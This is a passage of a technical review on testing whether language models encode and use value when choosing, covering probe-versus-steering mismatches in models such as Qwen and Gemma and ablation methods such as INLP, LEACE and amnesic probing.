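A direction in the language model Qwen3-8B shows a similar split, this time between confidence and choice. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction that encodes how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works the criterion out. The researchers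 took the first paragraph written after that discovery and computed

v = average over conversations of (mean h after the criterion is met − mean h before it)

where h is Qwen's hidden state. On 25 new criteria, the axis separated the later hidden states from the earlier ones with a score above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22 (chance is 0.5). Position in the paragraph may have contributed to this score, because the words after the criterion is met always come later than the words before it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may have picked up quirks of its construction.

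It does generalise to tasks that look different. On 225 programming problems, hidden states for correct solutions lay farther along the axis than those for the same solutions with the lines shuffled (by 1.05 standard deviations) or the variable names obscured (by 0.69). On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reading dropped just before the model backtracked.

Steering along the axis at layer 21 changed the model's behavior in the expected ways. When the researchers asked the model whether its partial solution to an AIME problem would be correct, steering upward made it answer "yes" more often. When they asked whether the solution would be incorrect, steering upward made it answer "yes" less often, so the direction doesn't simply make the word "yes" more likely. Upward steering also made backtracking less common and code shorter, with fewer comments. Downward steering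 had the opposite effects.

The results were different for choice among options. The researchers gave the model short lists of items, such as dolphin, broccoli, bolt cutter and accordion, and asked which one stood out the most. They steered along the value axis only at the words for one item. Averaged over ten items, the model picked the steered item about 38 percent of the time with little or no steering, and less often as steering grew stronger in either direction. If the model chose by the value encoded on this axis, steering up and steering down should have had opposite effects. The decline in both directions looks more like interference with how the model processes the item.

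Steering along a second direction, the "boundary" axis, shows that an intervention at these words can affect the choice. This axis contrasts the whole paragraph written after the first positive feedback with the paragraph before it. Steering an item upward along it at layer 19 raised the selection rate from 37.7 to 44.1 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis encodes how good something is, or how likely it is to win approval. The effect is modest, and the two axes are imperfectly matched for comparison because they were read at different layers.

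The researchers also ran a test without steering, in which they changed the model's preferences by training. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a particular word from a list, using a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The copies went from picking the trained word 27 percent of the time to 88 percent. In ten of these copies, the researchers checked how often the trained word had the highest reading of any option on the value axis. That percentage rose only from 19.3 to 20.2 at the words in the prompt, but from 24.1 to 35.9 in the model's own answer. For the boundary axis, it rose in both places.

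The models' choices changed greatly while the value-axis readings of the options in the prompt stayed about the same. The reading rose only once the word appeared as the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models compare options by their value-axis readings in the prompt. The models could still compare them later, at the position just before the answer, in a form that neither the steering nor these readings would detect.

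### Persisting with a plan

Jiang and colleagues think the axis helps determine whether the model stays on its present course or changes direction. That decision needs only one value and a standard to hold it against:

continue if V(current plan) > k

Under such a rule, the absolute level of value matters, so adding the same amount to every option no longer cancels out. Suppose a network evaluates options one at a time and accepts the first that exceeds a standard of 5. If the first option is worth 4 and the second is worth 6, it takes the second. If an experimenter adds 2 to both, it takes the first. If the better option had come first, the network would have taken it with or without the boost. Swapping the order would therefore reveal the rule, because the boost shifts choices toward whichever option comes first. The boost would not change the choices of a network that compares all the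 options side by side.

A model that reasons in writing could easily choose in this sequential way, and the value axis might then affect which option it chooses. Steering at the words of the prompt doesn't test this, because the model has not yet committed to an option at that point. A better test would steer while the model is considering each option in its reasoning, and would present the options in both orders.

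The axis might also control how assertively the model writes rather than how persistent it is. The researchers detected backtracking by searching for phrases such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Actually". A direction that only made the model's prose more assertive would also reduce these phrases, and probably comments in code, without making the model more likely to stick with a failing method. Checking whether the model changes its method would distinguish these explanations.

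Another experiment suggests that the axis matters in ordinary, unsteered writing. When the researchers told 20 of the retrained models to name their variables after the word they had learned to prefer, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Other words did not have this effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when told to use it. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that a favored word raises the model's confidence in unrelated work. A simpler explanation may be that the models learned to associate the preferred word with brevity, because in training it had been a complete and correct answer on its own.

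## Steering: adding value to one option

If a network chooses by value, raising the value it represents for one option should make it pick that option more often. The simplest way to try this is to add a candidate value direction to the hidden states at the words that describe the option. This gives almost complete control over choices in one language model but has little effect in others, even where a probe reads value very accurately. A positive result is also ambiguous, because a network that never computes value can respond to the added direction as if it did.

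### The procedure

The experiment has five steps:

1. Fit a direction d to hidden states from options shown one at a time, and scale it to length 1.
2. Pick a layer and measure the average length N of the hidden states there.
3. Put options A and B in one prompt, run the network and record its choice.
4. Run it again, changing h to h + αd at every word of A, where α = cN for some small fraction c. In the two-sided version, also change h to h − αd at every word of B.
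5. Repeat with negative c, at several strengths, with A and B in the opposite order, and with a matched control direction.

If each unit of push adds s to an option's score, a push of size α moves the choice margin by αs in the one-sided version and by 2αs in the two-sided version.

Setting the strength as a fraction of N matters because the length of hidden states varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give typical lengths of about 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, 40 for Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 for Gemma-3-12B at the layers they steered. *Representation Without Control*, whose steering left the median bet unchanged, used raw strengths of up to 150 on Gemma 3 4B. If that model's hidden states are close in length to Gemma-3-12B's, the strongest steering was well under 1 percent of their length, and the null result may show only that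 the steering was too weak.

A push can also be too strong. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B between conflicting instructions. An automatic checker gave one setting a score of 0.276, although 98.3 percent of the outputs were repetition loops. Researchers therefore often have another model judge whether the steered outputs are coherent. Sadeghi and Becker instead measure how much the same push disturbs the model on unrelated text:

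K = average over neutral sentences x of Σ_v p₀(v|x) log(p₀(v|x) / p₁(v|x))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities that the next word is v, without and with steering. It is fairer to compare two directions at equal K than at equal length, since one may disrupt the model far more than another of the same length.

### The preference vector in Gemma-3-27B

The strongest steering result on choice comes from Gilg and colleagues. They showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and had it choose one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices they fitted a utility μ to each task, using a model in which

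P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Value in this study therefore means whatever makes the model choose a task, with no independent measure of benefit.

They then fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the marker that closes the user's message, with each task shown alone. On new tasks, its predictions correlated at 0.867 with utilities from a separate round of choices. The correlation was still 0.834 when they fitted the probe without any tasks on the same topic. The probe also predicted utilities better than one fitted to a text-embedding model's embeddings of the same tasks.

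For steering, they used the probe's weights as d. They chose layer 23 after a trial on 50 pairs, then measured the effect on 150 other pairs, each in both orders. With the two-sided push, the chance of picking the steered task rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06, excluding refusals. Steering was about as effective when one task was harmful and the other benign, so it didn't only change choices that were nearly tied. A random direction at the same strength had no effect.

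Two of the 150 pairs had also appeared in the trial, about 36 others shared a task with it, and the researchers chose 0.06 as the endpoint after seeing the results. These flaws could slightly exaggerate the effect, but they can't explain a swing from one extreme to the other.

The one-sided version is closer to adding value to one option, but its results are less clear. On pairs of benign tasks, pushing a task down could make the model avoid it every time, but pushing it up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. If the network simply compared two scores, raising one by x would have the same effect as lowering the other by x. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most benign tasks so highly that their value can't increase much. The downward push might also make the task hard for the model to understand, so it chooses the other one. The pairs that included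 a harmful task are evidence against this second explanation, because upward and downward pushes worked about equally well there.

Probes could predict utility at almost every layer, with a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2 and the best generalisation at layer 32. But steering with each layer's own probe worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. A plausible reason is that the model's middle layers gather the information used for the choice from the words of the tasks. The value would still be readable at those words in later layers, but changing it there would be too late to affect the choice.

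Gilg and colleagues could not repeat the result on Qwen-3.5-122B. Qwen's probe was better than Gemma's at the steered layer (0.946 versus 0.874), but steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Raising the steering strength to twice the typical length of the hidden state did not help much. They note that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through a few of many subnetworks, and that steering is known to be weaker in such models.

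The choice of layers is another possible explanation. The pilot used ten pairs and tried six layers, at 25, 50, 58, 69, 79 and 90 percent of the model's depth. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, the effective range ran from about 27 to 42 percent. If Qwen's range is similar, the pilot tested no layers within it.

### Why an earlier attempt found a weak effect

An earlier forum post on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported a much weaker effect from the same two-sided push on the same model.

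| | Forum post | Gilg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe's correlation on new tasks | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Layer of the steering direction | 31 | 23 |
| Strength at the reported effect | 3 percent | 6 percent |
| Test pairs | 300 borderline pairs | 150 pairs, balanced for harm |
| Effect on choice | shift of about 17 percent | from about 1 to 99 percent |
| Random direction | −0.8 percent | no effect |

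The probe hardly improved between the two, so better decoding doesn't explain the change. The choice of pairs doesn't obviously explain it either. The post used pairs on which the model picked each task between 20 and 80 percent of the time, which should be the easiest to flip. However, it averaged over both orders to find them, so some could have been pairs on which the model always picked whichever task came first, and those would be hard to flip.

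Steering strength probably contributed less to the gap than it seems to. In the post, the effect was largest at 3 percent, and the outputs lost coherence beyond 5 percent, so stronger steering along that direction would not have closed the gap.

The most likely remaining cause is the layer. The direction used in the post came from layer 31, where the probe worked best, but the post does not specify the layer at which it was added. If that was also layer 31, it was past the range in which steering later proved most effective. Another experiment in the post fits this explanation. When the model rated single tasks, steering at the task's words had no noticeable effect, but steering at the position just before the answer did. Steering at a late layer would produce this pattern if the model had already processed the task's words in earlier layers. Repeating the post's experiments with only the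 layer changed would settle the question, but nobody has reported doing this.

### Emotion vectors and electrical stimulation

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences with directions for emotions. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for every ordered pair of 64 activities, and converted the answers to Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They then steered half the activities, using vectors 0.5 times as long as a typical hidden state. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an evenly matched activity's chance of being preferred would rise from 50 percent to about 77 percent with the first change and fall to about 15 percent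 with the second. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's reading had predicted preference without steering. The readings predicted preference about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. In Gemma, too, steering had a strong effect only in a limited range of layers.

The steering was strong enough to change which activity the model described. At the same strength, the researchers steered the words about defrauding elderly people of their savings toward "blissful" and asked the model to describe the activity. It wrote about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. A model that prefers the steered option may therefore be choosing a different activity rather than valuing the original one more. At a strength of 0.3, the model still described the activity as fraud but called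 it delightful, so experiments at that strength would be easier to interpret.

In monkeys, the effect of electrically stimulating the brain also depends on the strength of the stimulation. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain whose neurons carry value signals. Low currents raised the subjective value of individual offers and biased choices in the predicted direction. High currents disrupted how the monkeys valued and compared offers, and made their choices more variable.

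### Pain and pleasure in Gemma-2-9B

Steering can have only a weak effect on a model's choices even when value can be decoded perfectly. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B play a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In some prompts they added that picking 3 would cause pain, and in others that picking 2 would bring pleasure. They computed a valence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts.

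From the first layers on, linear probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt perfectly. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers scored the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to, and word counts alone scored 0.74 (chance is 0.5).

The researchers measured choice by the margin of 2 over 3. Without steering, it averaged 1.25, which corresponds to a 78 percent chance of picking 2 over 3. Steering at the last word of the prompt at layer 15 raised the margin by 0.94 at a strength of +200 and lowered it by 1.56 at −200, for chances of about 90 and 42 percent. The curve was flat near zero strength. To check that their setup could produce and detect a large effect, the researchers also steered along the difference between the model's output weights for "2" and "3". At the same strengths, this moved the margin by +50 and −59.

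At layer 13, steering along the valence direction toward pleasure made 2 less likely, the opposite of the expected effect. The steering tests did not include a random direction, so it's hard to tell how much of a shift of about 1 would come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Bianco and Shiller studied only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, and the effect may be stronger in later ones.

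But there is a more basic problem with treating this as evidence against choosing by value. Attaching pleasure to 2 raises the value of 2, and attaching pain to 3 lowers the value of 3. In symbols, with p for the size of either change,

pleasure prompt: m = (u(2) + p) − u(3)

pain prompt: m = u(2) − (u(3) − p)

Because the two margins are equal, moving the hidden state from the average pain prompt toward the average pleasure prompt replaces one reason for picking 2 with another. Even a model that chose strictly by value might therefore barely respond. A more precise test would steer only at the words that describe one option, to change the value of 2 or of 3 rather than shift the whole prompt from pain toward pleasure.

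### Why the best probe is usually not the best push

A probe may read value accurately along a direction that is a poor one to push. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers,

h₁ = y + e and h₂ = e

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and e is noise that varies from text to text. The best probe is h₁ − h₂, because the subtraction removes the noise and leaves y. Its direction is (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in h₁, so the difference between their average hidden states is (1, 0).

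If the later layers read h₁, a push of length 1 along (1, 0) changes h₁ by 1. A push of the same length along the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2, changes h₁ by only 0.71 and also changes h₂, which has nothing to do with truth. If the later layers instead computed h₁ − h₂, the probe's direction would work better. The better choice therefore depends on the network.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions that runs from a noise-correcting probe to the plain mean difference:

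w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, and Σ describes how hidden states vary among texts of the same class. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, while a very large λ leaves only the direction of Δμ. In the example, if e has variance 1, λ = 1 gives the direction (2, −1), between the two extremes.

For truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment, the best probes lay near the noise-correcting end. They scored 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference. In a sweep over ten layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

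How much less effective the probe was for steering depended on the concept. With strengths set to give equal K, a direction near the best truthfulness probe moved the margin between true and false answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as the mean difference did. Much of this gap arose because the directions differed. The cosine between the probe end of the series and the mean difference, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.25 to 0.46. The experimenters could compensate by pushing only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard before reaching the limit on K.

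For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better than the mean difference. That advantage disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. There was also an exception for truthfulness. When the texts were the same, the direction near Gemma's best probe steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had become much weaker.

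*How Language Models Choose Sides* found a similar gap between decoding and steering. The direction that best separated its classes raised the measured success of steering only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of four separately fitted probes raised it to 0.530. Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied directions that make a model carry out a task even though applying the model's own output weights to its hidden states did not reveal the answer. In five of ten such cases, a small nonlinear probe also failed to find the answer.

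A weak effect from steering along a value probe is therefore poor evidence that value plays no part in choice. The same study should also try steering with the difference in mean activations between high-value and low-value options, and should search for the best steering layer separately from the best reading layer. Gilg and colleagues' pilot on Qwen used only the probe's direction. They also used a probe on Gemma, where steering succeeded, so the mismatch between reading and steering doesn't always prevent steering.

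### The shopping network under steering

A strong effect can mislead as well. The shopping network chooses by quality q and ignores cheapness c, so it picks option A, at (3, 1), over option B, at (2, 4). The probe direction for value is (1, 1)/√2. Adding 2 units along it to B gives

(2, 4) + 2 × (0.71, 0.71) = (3.41, 5.41)

B now has the higher quality, so the network picks it. The experimenter has raised the decoded value of B from 6 to 8.83 and flipped the choice, as the hypothesis predicts. But the flip came entirely from the 1.41 units that the push added to q, and the network never computed q + c.

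Comparing the value direction with random directions would not reveal this. Suppose q and c are two of the 4,096 numbers in a larger hidden state. A random direction of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, along any one of them, so adding 2 units of it would change q by about 0.03. B needs more than 1 extra unit of quality to overtake A, so practically no random direction would flip the choice, while the value direction would. This difference shows that the value direction overlaps with something the network uses, but quality alone is enough to explain the overlap.

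*Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports steering that had a specific effect on a model's choices but may not have acted on value. A Qwen model could answer each of 100 questions from either of two documents, which were presented in both orders. Without steering, it used the second document in 51.5 percent of cases. A positive push raised this to 74.7 percent of decided cases and a negative push lowered it to 32.2 percent, while a matched random direction left it between 51.0 and 52.3 percent. Of the 78 switches between documents, 76 went the intended way. The push acted at the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, so it may have changed which document the model selected without changing how it rated either one.

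Adding a random direction can also change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the share of one kind of output by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random pushes made some larger Qwen models drift toward English. Testing many random directions shows how sensitive a model is to pushes in general, and a candidate direction has to have a larger effect than they do.

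The effect of steering also depends on how the experimenter sets its strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) steered along random directions at a fixed strength and got average accuracies of 23 to 36 percent on its tasks, depending on the model. When the strength varied with the context, accuracy rose to between 47 and 72 percent. The varying strength can carry information about the input, so a random direction is a fair control only if its strength follows the same rule as the candidate direction's.

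To expose the overlap in the shopping network, the experimenter can remove from the value direction the part that the choice reads. Let r be the choice readout, the direction along which a hidden state raises an option's score. The remaining part of d is

d⊥ = d − (d·r / ‖r‖²) r

Here r is (1, 0), so d⊥ points along (0, 1), the cheapness axis. Each push below raises the decoded value of B by the same amount.

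| Push on option B | Quality and cheapness of B | Decoded value of B | Network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4) | 6 | A |
| 2 units along (1, 1)/√2 | (3.41, 5.41) | 8.83 | B |
| 2.83 units along (1, 0) | (4.83, 4) | 8.83 | B |
| 2.83 units along (0, 1) | (2, 6.83) | 8.83 | A |

If the network chose by value, the last push would have raised B's score as much as the other two did. In such a network r would be (1, 1), the value direction would lie entirely along r, and d⊥ would be zero. Any push that raised q + c would then also make the option more attractive.

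In a trained network, r has to be estimated, for instance from how much the choice margin changes when each number in the hidden state changes slightly. A small push at right angles to this estimate will leave the choice almost unchanged whatever the network is doing, so the unchanged choice means little on its own. It is informative here because the push also raised the option's value.

A higher probe reading does not guarantee that the value went up. In the truthfulness example, lowering h₂ raises the probe's reading h₁ − h₂ but doesn't make the statement any truer. Steering along d⊥ could likewise raise the reading without raising the value, and an experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use value to choose. With the shopping network, a real price cut would show whether a cheaper option B produces the state (2, 6.83). Swapping in hidden states from such real options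 avoids relying on artificially steered states.

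## Ablation: removing value and seeing what survives

Ablation tests whether a network ordinarily chooses by value more directly than steering does, because it removes information without pushing the network toward any particular option. If the network does choose by value, its choices should stop following value once value is gone from its hidden states. But it is hard to remove all of the value and nothing else. If some value remains, the network can keep choosing by it, which makes value seem unnecessary. Almost any quantity can seem essential if the ablation also removes other information the network uses.

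### What each erasure method guarantees

The simplest method is the single projection defined earlier, which for a direction d of length 1 becomes

h′ = h − (h·d)d

After the ablation, h′·d = 0, so the probe that supplied d gives the same answer for every input, but other probes may still work. In the truthfulness example, the hidden state was (y + e, e), with y marking truth and e noise, and the best probe lay along (1, −1)/√2. Removing that direction leaves y/2 + e in both places, which still depends on y. If e is normally distributed with variance 1 and half the statements are true, a new probe still classifies about 60 percent of them correctly.

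Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the step. It fits a linear classifier, removes the directions the classifier uses, fits another to what remains, and stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. In the example, the second round removes (1, 1)/√2 and leaves nothing, so it removes the noise as well.

Mean projection finds its directions without training a classifier. For each class, it takes the average hidden state, subtracts the average of all the other classes, and removes the resulting direction. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, changes the hidden states as little as it can while removing everything a linear probe could use. For a single number v, it amounts to

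h′ = h − k (w·(h − h̄)) / (w·k)

where h̄ is the average hidden state, k lists the covariance of each coordinate with v, and w is the best linear probe for v. LEACE therefore reads with the probe's direction but subtracts along k, which for two classes is the difference between their averages.

| Method | What it leaves of (y + e, e) | What holds afterwards, on the data used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
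| One projection | (y/2 + e, y/2 + e) | The original probe no longer works |
| INLP | (0, 0) | The last classifier barely beats guessing the most common class |
| Mean projection | (0, e) | All classes have the same average hidden state |
| LEACE | (ȳ + e, e), where ȳ is the average of y | No linear probe beats a constant guess |

All four methods can miss a quantity that the network encodes nonlinearly.

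### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether a model uses a property. They removed a grammatical property from the last hidden states of the language model BERT and measured how well BERT could still predict words. If BERT uses the property, its predictions should get worse.

They added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any deletion of that size would do. The other restores the property by attaching a short vector representing the correct label to each hidden state and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

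The table gives percentages. Untouched, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly; the words were visible in its input, which made the task easy.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Share of the most common label | Words predicted after removal | After random removal | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
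| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases much more accurately than guessing would, yet removing this information from BERT did not hurt its performance. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal.

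The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall from 94 to 7 percent suggests. To erase these relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests with different erasure methods. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For grammatical relations, accuracy was 8.7 percent after INLP and 4.7 percent after random removal, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used the property.

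Mean projection had to remove only 41 directions to erase the same property. Accuracy fell to 79.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent after removing 41 random directions. With LEACE, the figures were 86.8 and 93.7 percent. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, whereas the estimate from INLP was more than 80. Restoration also worked better after mean projection and LEACE, raising accuracy to about 97 percent, compared with 87 percent after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues warn that a few extreme hidden states can distort the class averages that mean projection depends on, so it needs the same controls.

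A full recovery after restoration doesn't prove that the original network relied on the label, because the retrained layer can learn to use a label that the original layer never used.

### Refitting the probe after the deletion

Many studies still remove only the probe's own direction, then treat a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the network needs the quantity and a small loss as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, added one step after the deletion, fitting a new probe to the hidden states to check whether the quantity was gone.

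The main experiments used small networks trained on sequences. In the Dyck task, the network reads a string of brackets and reports how many are open at each point. In the parity task, it reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. On Dyck, removing the probe's direction at a transformer's first layer reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe still decoded the number of open brackets perfectly. On parity, removing the direction reduced accuracy by at most a few percent, and a new probe was again as accurate as the old one.

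Jiang explains both results with an example in which the network stores a quantity twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy ruins the performance of a network that also uses the first copy, but has no effect on one that uses the second. Both networks still contain y after the removal, so neither result shows whether they could do the task without it.

The large loss on Dyck is still evidence about what the network uses when it is left intact, though use is a weaker claim than necessity. Removing other directions along which the hidden states varied about as much barely affected performance, so the later layers must have been using something along the probe's direction. It may have been the number of open brackets or something correlated with it.

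Replacing the single deletion with INLP reversed the conclusion on parity. Jiang measured damage as

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

For the parity transformer, the relative loss averaged 0.95, compared with 0.001 when the same number of random directions was removed. On Dyck, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer only 128 wide, and removing 100 random directions gave the transformer a relative loss of 0.59. The comparison is fairer at 32 directions, where the relative loss was 0.83 for INLP and 0.04 for random removal.

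One run gave the opposite result. It used a Mamba network, which carries a running memory instead of looking back over the sequence. INLP erased parity by removing 23 directions, and a new probe then scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network solved the task as well as before. A network that can do without a decodable value should give this result, but the result shows only that this network did not need a linear code for parity at that layer.

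Erasure was harder in larger, pretrained networks. Only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe to chance accuracy by removing 256 or fewer directions, so the measured losses probably understate the effect of full erasure. A pretrained Mamba lost 0.02 percent of its parity accuracy when Jiang removed the probe's direction and 89 percent when INLP removed a larger set of directions. The hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so removing that direction alone changed them very little.

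Where the deletion is made also matters. In Pythia-160M, a small language model fine-tuned on Dyck, the probe worked best at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which move information between positions, and compared doing so before and after the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. The two sets of effects were nearly uncorrelated (0.057).

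### When later layers compensate

Even completely erasing value at one layer can leave choices unchanged if later layers compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output added directly to the predicted word's score, and by how far that score fell when they replaced the output with one from another prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since the replacement can also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In their examples, a later attention layer added more to the score after the ablation than before.

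Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

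Part of this repair requires no backup component. Before a language model computes its word scores, it divides the last hidden state by a factor S proportional to its length. An ablation usually shortens the hidden state, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains gets larger. If D is the change in the head's direct contribution, and no other component reacts, the score z changes by

Δz = (S/S′ − 1) z + (S/S′) D

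With z = 10, D = −0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. It multiplies all the remaining scores by the same positive number, so it can distort choice margins but not how often choices flip.

Other components can also hide flips by compensating for the erased value. After erasing value at one layer, an experimenter can fit new probes at later layers to check whether it can be decoded again. If it can, the experimenter has to erase it at those layers too before an unchanged choice counts as evidence that the network doesn't use value. Each added layer increases the general damage, which makes the random control more important.

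### Value neurons and lost accuracy

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report the largest effect of deleting something labelled value, in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict, from a language model's hidden state, whether the model would answer a problem correctly, then ranked the hidden state's coordinates by the size of the probe's weights on them. They found that fewer than 1 percent of the coordinates predicted success about as well as the full set, and called these coordinates "value neurons".

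To test whether the model needed them, the researchers set the top 1 percent to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason. The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems on which it normally scored 75.2 percent.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-word neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
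| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

The next-word neurons came from a similar probe that predicted the next word instead of success. Wanda is a pruning method that selects parts of a network to remove based on the size of both the weights and the activations.

The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but that doesn't show that it compares options by value. The probe predicts a state value, which is the chance of success from the current state, and a state value can't rank the possible next steps. MATH500 problems also don't present options to choose from. A model that could no longer carry a digit or keep track of a variable would fail these problems too, even if its estimate of success were intact.

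Xu and colleagues cite a comparison with factual recall as evidence that the neurons are specific to reward. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero lowered accuracy by 38 points on MATH500 and 40 on GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another, so the model could still read a question and write an answer. But mathematical solutions take more steps than factual answers, which gives an error more chances to occur. If the deletion spoiled one step in a hundred, a solution of 100 steps would survive only 37 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for an answer of three steps. The comparison also covers only layer 2, where the damage to mathematics was mildest.

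ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, comes closer to testing choice. Accuracy on ARC fell from 82.2 to 66.2 percent, a smaller drop than on either set of mathematics problems. Even this drop could come from the model misunderstanding the questions. To show that the ablation impaired comparison, an experimenter would have to show that the model still understands each option but no longer prefers the better one.

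The authors describe these experiments as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". They leave open whether probes trained on different samples of the model's answers would select different neurons, and whether the selected neurons overlap with coordinates that hold unusually large numbers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that in many language models, a few coordinates are thousands of times larger than the typical one.

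Setting such a coordinate to zero disturbs all the others. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate of 1,000 and 3,583 coordinates of about 1. Zeroing the large coordinate reduces the state's length from about 1,002 to about 60. The next layer divides by a number proportional to this length, so every other coordinate becomes about 17 times larger than it would have been. This could break the model even if the deleted coordinate had nothing to do with value.

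Large coordinates can have different roles. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, traced those in the last layer of several language models to a tendency to predict common words. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) finds that removing a small set of "keystone neurons" makes a language model collapse completely, while removing the neurons with the largest weights does not. A probe for success could pick out neurons with either role if their activity happened to differ between easy and hard problems.

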